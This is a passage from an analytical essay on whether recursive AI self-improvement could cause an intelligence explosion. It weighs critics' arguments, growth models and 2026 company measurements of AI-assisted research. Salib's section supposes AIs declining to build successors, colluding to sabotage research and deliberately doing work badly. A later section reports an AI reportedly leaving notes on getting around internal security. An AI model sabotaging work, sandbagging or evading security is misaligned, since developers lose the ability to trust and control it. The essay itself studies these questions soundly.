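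Growth can be hyperbolic for a while. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known model published in 1960, it became infinite by 2026. Growth has slowed since then, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Similarly, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how recursive self-improvement could produce hyperbolic growth in AI, but adds that frictions in finite systems typically bend such curves into an S shape long before they reach infinity.

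Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the same of self-improving AI. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the effort needed to keep doubling the power of computer chips rose eighteenfold. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems, not the researchers, so an AI doing the research would face it too.

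That seems right, but it doesn't tell us whether the growth would slow. Chips kept improving through those 43 years because companies kept putting more money and people into them. If better AI means many more AI researchers, effort might increase faster than the problems get harder. The outcome depends on which grows faster, and several writers have since tried to express this in equations. Thorstad thinks an explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs a much better argument than its defenders have given, though he doesn't claim that diminishing returns settle the matter.

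His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Self-improvement may depend on mines, power stations and chip factories as well as software, and it isn't plausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong objection to an explosion within days but a much weaker one to a dangerous acceleration, because at ten times the speed, a decade of research would take a year.

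Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research that found exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and some other tasks.

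The chess and Go results are weaker evidence of slow growth than they look, because ratings in these games are on a logarithmic scale. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Whether to measure growth in intelligence by rating or by odds is partly a matter of definition. Chalmers, arguing for the opposite conclusion, conceded that his own argument would fail on a suitably rescaled measure. This supports Thorstad's demand that believers say what "intelligence" they are measuring, but he must answer the same question before he can infer slow growth from a straight line on a chart.

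### The smaller claim

Some defenders have responded by claiming less. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that recursive self-improvement could still quickly bring about changes that matter for safety in the general-purpose models that companies now build. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, in *Rebooting the singularity*, separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They think the weak version is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend, though they also offer evidence and a mathematical model for the strong one.

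Much of Thorstad's critique doesn't apply to the smaller claim. He disputes that growth will continue over many orders of magnitude, and says that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. But he also explains how giving up the explosion weakens the case for fearing AI. If progress is slower, rivals and governments have more time to react, so it is harder to argue that a single AI would end up in control. If the AI is less powerful, someone has to show that it could actually destroy humanity, which even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do. And if the danger is further off, safety research done today may prove irrelevant.

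The last of these problems has become less pressing now that AI does a measurable share of the work at the companies that build it, but the other two remain. A rise in ability fast enough to defeat existing safety tests would be a serious problem, but far less serious than everyone dying. "Rapid" and "safety-relevant" are also loose terms, so almost any outcome could fit the smaller claim unless its defenders say roughly how large a rise they expect and how quickly.

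In the comments on Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's post about their paper, one reader doubted a step of the argument, that running more copies of an AI researcher is like hiring more people. The reader's reason was that each new person brings different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. The copies could work on separate tasks and retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring engineers has to settle for less and less talented ones.

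The commenter accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would entrench all her blind spots. Both have a point, and it would take an experiment to settle the disagreement. A laboratory could give the same research problems to one, ten and a thousand copies of a model, and measure how much further the larger teams get.

### Limits on what an algorithm can do for itself

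Other critics have looked for obstacles within the AI itself. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of growth in intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out, and intelligence grows by a constant amount each year.

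To find out how recalcitrance behaves, Benthall considers one task that any intelligent system needs, which is prediction. He models the system as a Bayesian reasoner. It starts with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before it has seen any data, and uses the rules of probability to update these as data come in. It can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but only until they are perfect.
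- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could do with a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one, because any good reason to change the prior would have to come from data.
- It can get better data. Benthall finds no upper limit here, but the system has to get the data from the world, and he can't say how hard that will be without knowing what world it is in.

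He concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very far by rewriting its own code, and that policymakers should worry about who has access to data.

The best reply to Benthall is that a limit doesn't slow a system down until the system gets near it. Exact Bayesian updating takes far too much computation for any real computer on most interesting problems, so today's approximations may be enormously far from a perfect calculation. Benthall's model doesn't establish how much of that distance an AI could cover. He also rules out only improvement that a program makes alone, with fixed hardware and no new data. Companies regularly buy chips and collect data for their AI systems, and in some fields a system can produce its own data, for example by playing chess against itself. Benthall himself says that his argument isn't decisive, but it helps show what resources an intelligence explosion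 would need, such as more hardware and data.

### Why an AI might decline

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Salib (2024) argues that the standard reasons for fearing advanced AI also give an AI reason to fear its own successor. He accepts those reasons and does not dispute the growth rates.

Suppose engineers reward an AI for making paper clips, and during training it comes to value bending metal because bending earned the reward. The AI then considers training a more capable successor on the same reward. The successor may discover that casting paper clips is more efficient than bending them, and come to value casting. It would make more paper clips, but to the first AI it would be a powerful rival with the wrong aims, so the first AI has good reason not to build it.

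Training does sometimes teach an AI the wrong aim in this way. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for using keys to open chests in a virtual world. In training there were always more chests than keys, so it learned to pick up every key. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept gathering keys it didn't need before opening the last chest.

Salib expects an AI to understand this danger before it can do anything about it. Most people can understand a film about rebellious machines, few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody knows how to make sure that a more capable system has the aims its maker intended. If machines gain these three abilities in the same order, an AI that could improve itself would prefer to wait. He therefore predicts a plateau at about the human level, at least if the AIs can influence the outcome. He suggests that a few of them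 might work together to sabotage human research, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to code.

The argument uses Yudkowsky's own reasoning against the usual account of self-improvement. Yudkowsky said that he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder. By the same reasoning, an AI that cares about its present aims should be wary of a redesign that might change them. Chalmers had also thought that an intelligence explosion was most likely to fail for lack of motivation, because either people would decide not to build such machines or the machines would decide not to build successors.

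But recursive self-improvement can happen without an AI that wants to improve itself, if a company that wants a better product tells its current model to help build the next one. Salib grants that people could use unaware, tool-like systems to improve AI, but sets this aside because he is answering the classic argument about AIs that pursue their own goals. He also grants that humans could push AI past the human level themselves. Human-directed improvement is much closer than the classic argument to what is now happening at Anthropic and OpenAI, where staff assign research to AI agents.

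A model in that position could refuse, or do the work badly on purpose, but its developers would probably treat that as a fault and try to train it away. Reluctance among later machines might also come too late. Chalmers thought an explosion might well be inevitable if the first machine more intelligent than any human strongly wanted to create a better one. If other such machines came before one with that desire, he thought they might be able to hold it back. Salib's argument is a good reason to doubt that self-improvement would be automatic, but a much weaker reason to think it won't happen.

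### The break that had not appeared

Some critics argue from the historical record instead. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) points out that nobody had observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good's article. El Louadi also says that self-improvement experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles, and that human researchers had come up with every major new design of the previous few years.

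El Louadi's main evidence is a chart of *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the data it is tested on, from 2012 to 2025. The line falls smoothly, which fits researchers' scaling laws for how loss falls as developers use more computing power. An explosion would have shown up as a sudden bend, and he took the absence of a bend as evidence against the hypothesis.

This claim is now out of date. OpenAI published its own record of loss in November 2026, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated from it that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Human researchers may have found the improvements, so this doesn't show that AI was responsible. But nobody can now cite an unbroken trend as evidence that self-improvement isn't happening.

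The chart could not have supported the claim even in 2025. El Louadi explains that its line shows losses he calculated by applying a scaling law to figures for the growth of computing power, not measured losses. If the real losses had suddenly started to fall faster than the law predicts, the line would have looked the same.

A second chart shows yearly spending on research and development rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. El Louadi reads this as diminishing returns. But the maximum score on MMLU is 100%, so models that already answer most questions correctly can't keep gaining 16 points a year.

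His observation that people were still doing the inventing was better evidence, though it too has become dated as AI has taken on more of the research. Believers can also reply that AI had not yet reached the threshold, just as Fermi's reactor did not sustain a chain reaction until after its 56th layer. But they could give the same reply in any year without rapid progress. Anyone who relies on it should be able to say where the threshold is, or at least how we would know we had passed it.

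### Three questions for anyone who expects an explosion

The critics' test is whether someone who expects an intelligence explosion can say what quantity will grow, how each increase leads to the next, and what would stop the growth.

Before his experiment began, Fermi could have said that the number of free neutrons would grow, because each atom that split would cause slightly more than one other to split. He could also have said that putting the control rods back would end the reaction.

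Good could name a quantity (intelligence) and a step (better designers make better machines), but he didn't say how much better, and he mentioned nothing that would make the gains run out. Chalmers does much better. He offers programming ability as one quantity that might grow, states exactly how each gain has to lead to the next, and lists what could go wrong, from diminishing returns to lack of interest. He knows which steps his argument needs, so it is unfair to accuse him of mistaking a good story for an explanation, but he lacks evidence that the crucial step holds. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) has tried to state measurable conditions under which AI's abilities would run away. It also distinguishes growth that becomes infinite by some date from growth that is extremely fast but always finite.

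The critics should have to answer similar questions. Thorstad has at least partly done so by inviting believers to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth, and he says none has yet appeared. Hanson wanted a concept of self-improvement that had already yielded correct predictions about observable cases. In 2008 such a concept could hardly be tested, because no AI system was doing a significant amount of AI research. Several companies now have such systems and keep records of what they do, so researchers can begin to check whether each gain in ability makes the next one easier to get.

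## The case that the mechanism can be written down and measured

Whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier is a question about returns on investment. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A company or an AI puts mental work into making larger, faster or better-designed artificial minds, which then do mental work of their own. The return is the amount of new work these minds do relative to the work put in.

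People who take this approach can answer the charge of false understanding without claiming that an intelligence explosion is likely. A geologist can explain how stress builds up along a fault until it slips, even if she can't say whether there will be an earthquake this century. Her explanation counts as understanding because it names quantities that others can measure, and those measurements could prove her wrong. Proponents argue that recursive self-improvement likewise has a mechanism researchers can state, that it becomes explosive only when a few quantities have certain values, and that researchers need to measure those quantities.

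### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky again began with Fermi's reactor, though he said he meant it only as a simple process to start with, not as an argument by analogy. He then described three worlds that differ in how much a given amount of mental work achieves.

In the "intelligence fizzle", each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work. An AI that puts *w* units of work into improving itself gets back only the natural logarithm of *w*, so 1,000 units return about 6.908. Reinvesting those along with the original 1,000 raises the return to about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Engineers might build AIs as gifted as John von Neumann, but millions of them would accomplish little more than one, and it would be cheaper to employ people.

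"Intelligence combustion" resembles the present world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting what it produces and discovers. In this scenario, the economy's growth rate gradually rises as AIs take over more of the mental work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would come to double every one to twelve months. Growth that fast would be unprecedented, but people would have some chance to react.

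Yudkowsky argued for an "intelligence explosion" partly by repeating his earlier argument that an AI, unlike people, could improve the system that does its thinking. He also argued from human evolution, in which later gains in intelligence don't seem to have needed exponentially more natural selection than earlier ones.

The speed of a feedback process depends on how long each cycle takes as well as how much each cycle adds. The reactor's output took two minutes to double only because the chain reaction depended on neutrons that emerge late. If the neutrons that emerge at once had produced the same multiplication factor on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, an AI that needs a new chip factory for every improvement will improve far more slowly than one that can rewrite its software in an afternoon, even if each improvement is the same size.

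Yudkowsky hoped for rough answers, such as whether self-improving AIs would pass a threshold at all, though he didn't think anyone could calculate that threshold as Fermi had for uranium. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and say which historical facts would refute it. Doing so would answer much of Hanson's complaint about untested concepts. But Yudkowsky posed this as an open problem, and his paper's own arguments for an intelligence explosion remained informal.

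### A growth equation for research

Ord traces the equation that several recent models use to the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 introduced a theory of growth in which new ideas become harder to find. For AI, one can write it like this:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *A* is the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given set of chips. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers.
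- *R* is the research input, such as the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) describes how well extra researchers add up. It is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.
- *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Doubling the number of researchers then speeds up progress by about 52%, since 2^0.6 is 1.52. Each doubling of *A* makes the remaining ideas harder to find and slows progress by about 24%, since 2^(−0.4) is 0.76. A human research staff of constant size would make slower and slower progress, as in Thorstad's fishing analogy.

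Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. The number of AI researchers rises in proportion to *A*, so we can replace *R* with *A* and let *c* absorb the number of chips:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ−β)

Each doubling of *A* now doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, and makes ideas harder to find, which multiplies the rate by 0.76. The product is 1.15, so growth accelerates. In general, growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

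Since the growth rate in this example rises by a factor of 1.15, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the exponents were the other way round, each would take about 1.15 times as long. Starting with a doubling that takes six months, the difference looks like this:

| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
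| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 6.9 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With λ − β at −0.2, this takes ten years. At 0.2 it takes less than three, and the doubling times of 6, 5.2, 4.5 months and so on never add up to more than about 46 months, so *A* becomes infinite in less than four years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. A model can describe a process well for a while and then fail, and an infinite answer is a sign that the model must fail before *A* becomes infinite.

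### Estimating the exponents

Historical data can be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β. If *A* grows steadily while research effort rises, the extra effort must be just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio then equals the number of times *A* has doubled divided by the number of times research effort has doubled.

We can try this on computer chips, whose power doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, or roughly once every two years. Research effort rose eighteenfold over the same period, which is slightly more than four doublings, so chip power doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. Chip research clearly got harder, as Thorstad says, but on these figures λ was still far greater than β. If chips could have done all the research needed to improve chips, progress would have accelerated, at least until something other than research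 held it back.

This calculation is about chips, and AI software could be very different. Ord cites a 2024 survey by Erdil and colleagues of methods for estimating how research effort turns into ideas, but he gives no figures for λ or β. Anyone using the model to predict an explosion has to supply those figures, and small errors in them may change the answer. For example, if software efficiency and research effort had both doubled about once a year, the ratio would be close to one, and a modest mistake in either measurement could change the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown.

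It also isn't obvious which improvements to count. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models on every combination of one year's published training methods and one year's public data, from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods only 3.7 times. The models were much smaller than those of leading companies, whose unpublished methods may also have improved more than the published ones.

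If the result holds for large models, it complicates the step in which AI labour replaces human labour. Some of the gain in data came from better filtering, which AI researchers could presumably improve further. But some came from collecting more of the web, and adding AI researchers would not supply another web's worth of data. This gives some support to Benthall's argument that data is the important limit on self-improvement.

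### Scarce chips

The equation assumes that research needs only researchers. AI research also needs experiments, which take computing power. Suppose research input depends equally on the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, so that *R* is the square root of their product. Suppose also that the company has enough chips for only a fixed number of experiments. Doubling the number of researchers then raises *R* by only 41%. With the same λ of 0.6 and β of 0.4, the exponent on *A* becomes 0.3 − 0.4, or −0.1. Each doubling of *A* takes about 1.07 times as long as the last, so the explosion no longer occurs.

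Better software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would restore some of the acceleration, and the company could buy more chips. But the example shows that measuring λ and β would not settle the question. We would also need to know how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. AI researchers might run fewer wasteful experiments if they could think about each one for the equivalent of a year, or they might find that most ideas that seem promising fail and that they can only find out which by trying them.

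### How long each round takes

Another difficulty, which Ord raises, is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI immediately began to do slightly better research. But someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*. It may be decades for a new method of making chips, months for training a large model, and seconds for a change to the code that surrounds a model and tells it how to work.

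If the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so *A* can't become infinite by then, no matter how large the gains are. Ord proves that *A* can become infinite by some date only if the generation times shrink so quickly that their total is finite and the gains add up without limit.

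Suppose successive rounds take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter, and so on. Their total length grows without limit, so *A* stays finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it by a billion. If the rounds instead start at 1 year and keep halving, as in Chalmers's example of faster hardware, their total length never exceeds two years, and *A* becomes infinite by then even if each round adds only the same fixed amount. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other.

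In the worked example, *A* has doubled 13 times after about 39 months, an 8,000-fold increase. The next doubling should take slightly less than a month, and the 31st less than three days. If training a new model still takes a month, each model must be many times better than the last to keep to this schedule, and eventually even that isn't enough.

Ord therefore separates two kinds of growth that the usual equation combines. In *singular* growth, *A* becomes infinite by some date. In growth that is only *super-exponential*, the percentage growth rate keeps rising but *A* is finite at every date. Suppose an AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after that, and so on. After a year it will be about 310 times as good as when it started, but it will never become infinitely good. The usual equation can't describe this case, because it raises *A* to a fixed power, which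 makes all super-exponential growth singular. Ord thinks that once the model includes a loop with a minimum length, we should expect returns strong enough to make growth accelerate to produce super-exponential growth that isn't singular.

He finds it quite plausible that progress will start at the speed of human research and then accelerate as AI takes over more of the work and shortens the loop. When the loop can't get much shorter, growth would settle at a constant but much faster rate, then slow as the software approaches a ceiling. The ceiling might be the best that any possible mind could do, but it could also be much lower, such as the limit of what a neural network can do or can learn from the available data. An intelligence explosion that ended early might leave AI far better than humans at some things and no better at others.

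Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth, because it depends on the whole curve, including the parts that nobody has reached. Finding that λ is greater than β today would be some evidence for an explosion, but λ might fall below β later. Ord suggests also tracking how quickly the generation time is falling and how far it could fall, and says governments might require companies to report it.

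Ord also notes that a model of this kind doesn't describe an explosion of *intelligence*. *A* measures efficiency, so when it rises a thousandfold, the company has a thousand times as many AI researchers, each as good as before. He considers this a lower bound, because AI could also use its time to make itself more intelligent. How to model that was an open problem in 2013 and still is.

### What the companies have measured

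Anthropic has published several measurements of how much its AI contributes to research. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code, not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would have been without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code plausibly means researchers are more than twice as productive.

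The gap between an eightfold gain and a twofold one is large, and none of these figures comes from comparing similar groups of staff with and without AI. Still, they make it hard to believe that AI has had no effect on the work. But a company can write code faster without improving its models faster. Anthropic found that human review became a new bottleneck once engineers were producing so much code.

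Another of Anthropic's measurements is better controlled. The company gives each new model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

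The task stayed the same, so this is good evidence that AI has become much better at one part of AI research, but it doesn't show whether such gains will continue. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it doesn't measure how much faster real training has become. Every model also starts with the same unimproved code, so the test compares how good models are at finding improvements but doesn't measure how quickly improvements become harder to find, which is Thorstad's concern.

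Anthropic also tested whether AI can choose the next step in research. It found 129 moments when researchers working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the AI or the human had the better idea. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in another 127 cases where the human had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. AI seems to be getting more useful to researchers who have gone wrong, but it would not yet be a good replacement for researchers who are doing well.

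OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used $23,000 a day.

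If all of a researcher's work consisted of such tasks, and the 46% that agents completed took none of her time, she would finish in 54% of the time, making her 1.85 times as fast. The real gain is probably lower, because she has to give instructions, check results and deal with failures. Some of the rise since March might also come from staff learning which tasks to hand over. But agents may be doing useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. The figures show AI taking on more of the research, but don't measure how much faster the resulting models improve.

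### Faster progress and its possible causes

OpenAI's record of loss comes closer to measuring progress itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of data, so the best way to follow progress is to measure how well each model predicts. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of their training.

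Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) made METR's calculation in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* by fitting two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a new model assigned to the correct next piece of code rose by 2% a year before that change and by 17% a year after it.

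El Louadi had looked for this sort of bend, but the faster line covers less than a year and is based on a handful of models. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write programs. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. He considers loss an excellent research tool but warns that it has several drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development.

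The main problem is that a curve can't show what caused it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong contributor gw thinks ordinary events could explain most of the acceleration. In this account, OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026. The improvements that human researchers had discovered in the meantime all arrived in one model. OpenAI also had unused computing power, which let it make several larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

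A similar argument applies to Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index of AI capability. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief posts started in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress on this index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress didn't double in speed until late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration, but nobody had suggested that explanation for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

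Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this account fairly well. Three of its four measures show an acceleration around the time companies began using reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The fourth shows none. It comes from a test that allows only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests the lack of acceleration may be because recent training hasn't focused on working under such conditions.

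AI agents may also have contributed. The two explanations could both be true, but they lead to different predictions. If OpenAI was catching up on delayed work, its loss should start to fall more slowly once it has used up the accumulated ideas and spare chips. If AI agents are responsible, the fast decline should continue or get steeper as they improve. So far, the evidence shows that AI does a growing share of the research and that progress on some measures has become much faster, but not that AI's growing share caused much of the speedup.

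### What AI researchers disagree about

The 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 disagreed about many of the same quantities. Only two clearly rejected the possibility that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that there is often no way to tell in advance which idea will change the field, which would make it hard to train an AI to find one.

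Staff at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, whereas academics were more likely to think it would need a conceptual breakthrough. Some company researchers said that they had seen progress from the inside and watched earlier objections turn out to be false. They thought academics were out of touch, and one participant said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies tend to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Participants also noted that strong believers often leave universities to join these companies. All of these explanations may be true, in which case we can infer little about whether researchers are right from where they work.

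The exact counts are tentative, because one author grouped the themes alone and an AI model sorted many of the participants' positions. The participants also spoke before the 2026 measurements existed. Several had said that evidence of AI doing long tasks by itself would change their minds, and one suggested watching for tasks that take a person 40 hours. At the time, AI could manage tasks of one or two hours. According to Anthropic, METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, though this measure only requires the model to succeed half the time. Ord warns against relying too heavily on such figures. An AI could become perfectly reliable at a certain kind of task, whatever its length, and still lack the creativity to do original research.

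Experts were still divided in July 2026, when Schlak (2026) spoke to several of them for the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* The computer scientist Jeff Clune gave self-improving AI a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five. He has a financial interest in the subject because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which had raised more than $650 million. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving systems for more than thirty years, expects the real leap to come when robots can build more robots. That would loosen the limit on hardware, though presumably not quickly.

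Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that the most important gap was in verification. An AI that can't tell whether its latest change is good may get stuck after the first round. Published experiments support him. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews systems that try to improve by criticising their own answers, and finds that they typically stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, they often get worse. Even the most advanced systems depend on tests that humans designed.

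How easily results can be checked could explain why AI has improved more at some research tasks than others. A computer can check within minutes whether a program runs faster, and Claude has become far better at making programs faster. Finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take months, and models still usually do worse at picking directions than a researcher who has chosen well. The growth equation leaves out this difference because *R* includes every researcher's work, whether or not anyone can tell if it was good.

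The equation gives people something to measure, which Good's three steps did not. Someone who doubts an explosion can now argue that λ is too small, that experiments can't be replaced by thought, or that each round takes too long. Evidence could resolve these disagreements. A critic could still object that an equation which allows for both a fizzle and an explosion explains neither, and that writing λ and β instead of "better machines make better machines" might make people feel they understand more than they do. That is a fair warning, especially while the values are so uncertain. It would be reasonable to say that researchers understand how an explosion could happen, but not whether the conditions for one hold.

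### From speed to danger

Even reliable values for λ and β would let us predict only how quickly AI improves. Yudkowsky said that a very fast takeoff is neither good nor bad in itself, because the outcome depends on what the AI is trying to do. The growth equation doesn't represent those aims. To explain why faster progress would be dangerous, we also need to identify some other process that could not keep up with it, or give a reason to expect that the AI would do harm.

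Safety testing might not keep up. Suppose it takes three months to test a new model thoroughly, and *A* grows as in the example with λ − β at 0.2. During a test at the start, *A* would rise by about 40%, so the results would still be somewhat relevant to the newest models. During a three-month test starting 39 months later, *A* would rise about twelvefold, and the results would describe a system that was long out of date. Ord makes the related point that if each newly released model is a much larger jump than the last, society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones.

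Testing might speed up too. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. If safety research has fewer problems with a clear score than other research does, it may benefit less from AI.

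An AI's aims could also make rapid progress dangerous by affecting its successors. Schlak cites a Reuters report that OpenAI staff had found notes left in the company's systems by one of its AIs. The notes reportedly described how future versions could get around internal security measures. Loss graphs and counts of completed tasks would not have revealed them.

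## The case that nobody knows, and what would follow

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to take over AI research from end to end. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, he wrote that this would lead to a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". Others think nobody understands AI well enough now to be confident of either disaster or safety, but they disagree about what follows. Yudkowsky took ignorance as a reason to worry more. The economist Tyler Cowen takes it as a reason to go ahead, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take it as a reason to keep probabilities of catastrophe out of policy.

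### Ignorance as a reason to worry

Astronomers can use records of past impacts to give a catastrophic asteroid strike a small annual probability, and physicists can use a precise, well-confirmed theory to rule out some imagined disasters. Nobody has such statistics or such a theory for AI, and Yudkowsky wrote in his chapter that this makes AI catastrophes "more worrisome, not less". He added that many cognitive biases get stronger when information is sparse, so people should take more care than usual when thinking about AI.

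How worrying an unknown risk is depends on what it's compared with. A mushroom that a picker can't identify is more worrying than one she knows is edible, but less worrying than one she knows is a death cap. Yudkowsky compared AI with risks that scientists know to be small, and an unknown risk does look worse than those. But good statistics on AI might have shown a large risk or a tiny one, so the lack of them isn't evidence of danger. Stronger biases aren't evidence of danger either, since they could push people towards alarm as easily as towards calm. Yudkowsky needs his other arguments, about what an AI would want and how quickly it could become powerful, to show that disaster is likely rather than just impossible to rule out.

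By 2016 he no longer claimed to know when this would happen. That year he commented on the economics blog Econlib that he couldn't name a year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, and that "nobody else has good knowledge either". He could still be sure of the outcome, just as a passenger can know he will reach the airport without being able to predict the turns.

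### Ignorance as a reason to go ahead

Cowen made this argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He pointed out that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would lead to. Printing made the scientific revolution possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody foresaw the effects of fossil fuels either. Cowen thought we are equally unable to foresee the medium- and long-term effects of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely.

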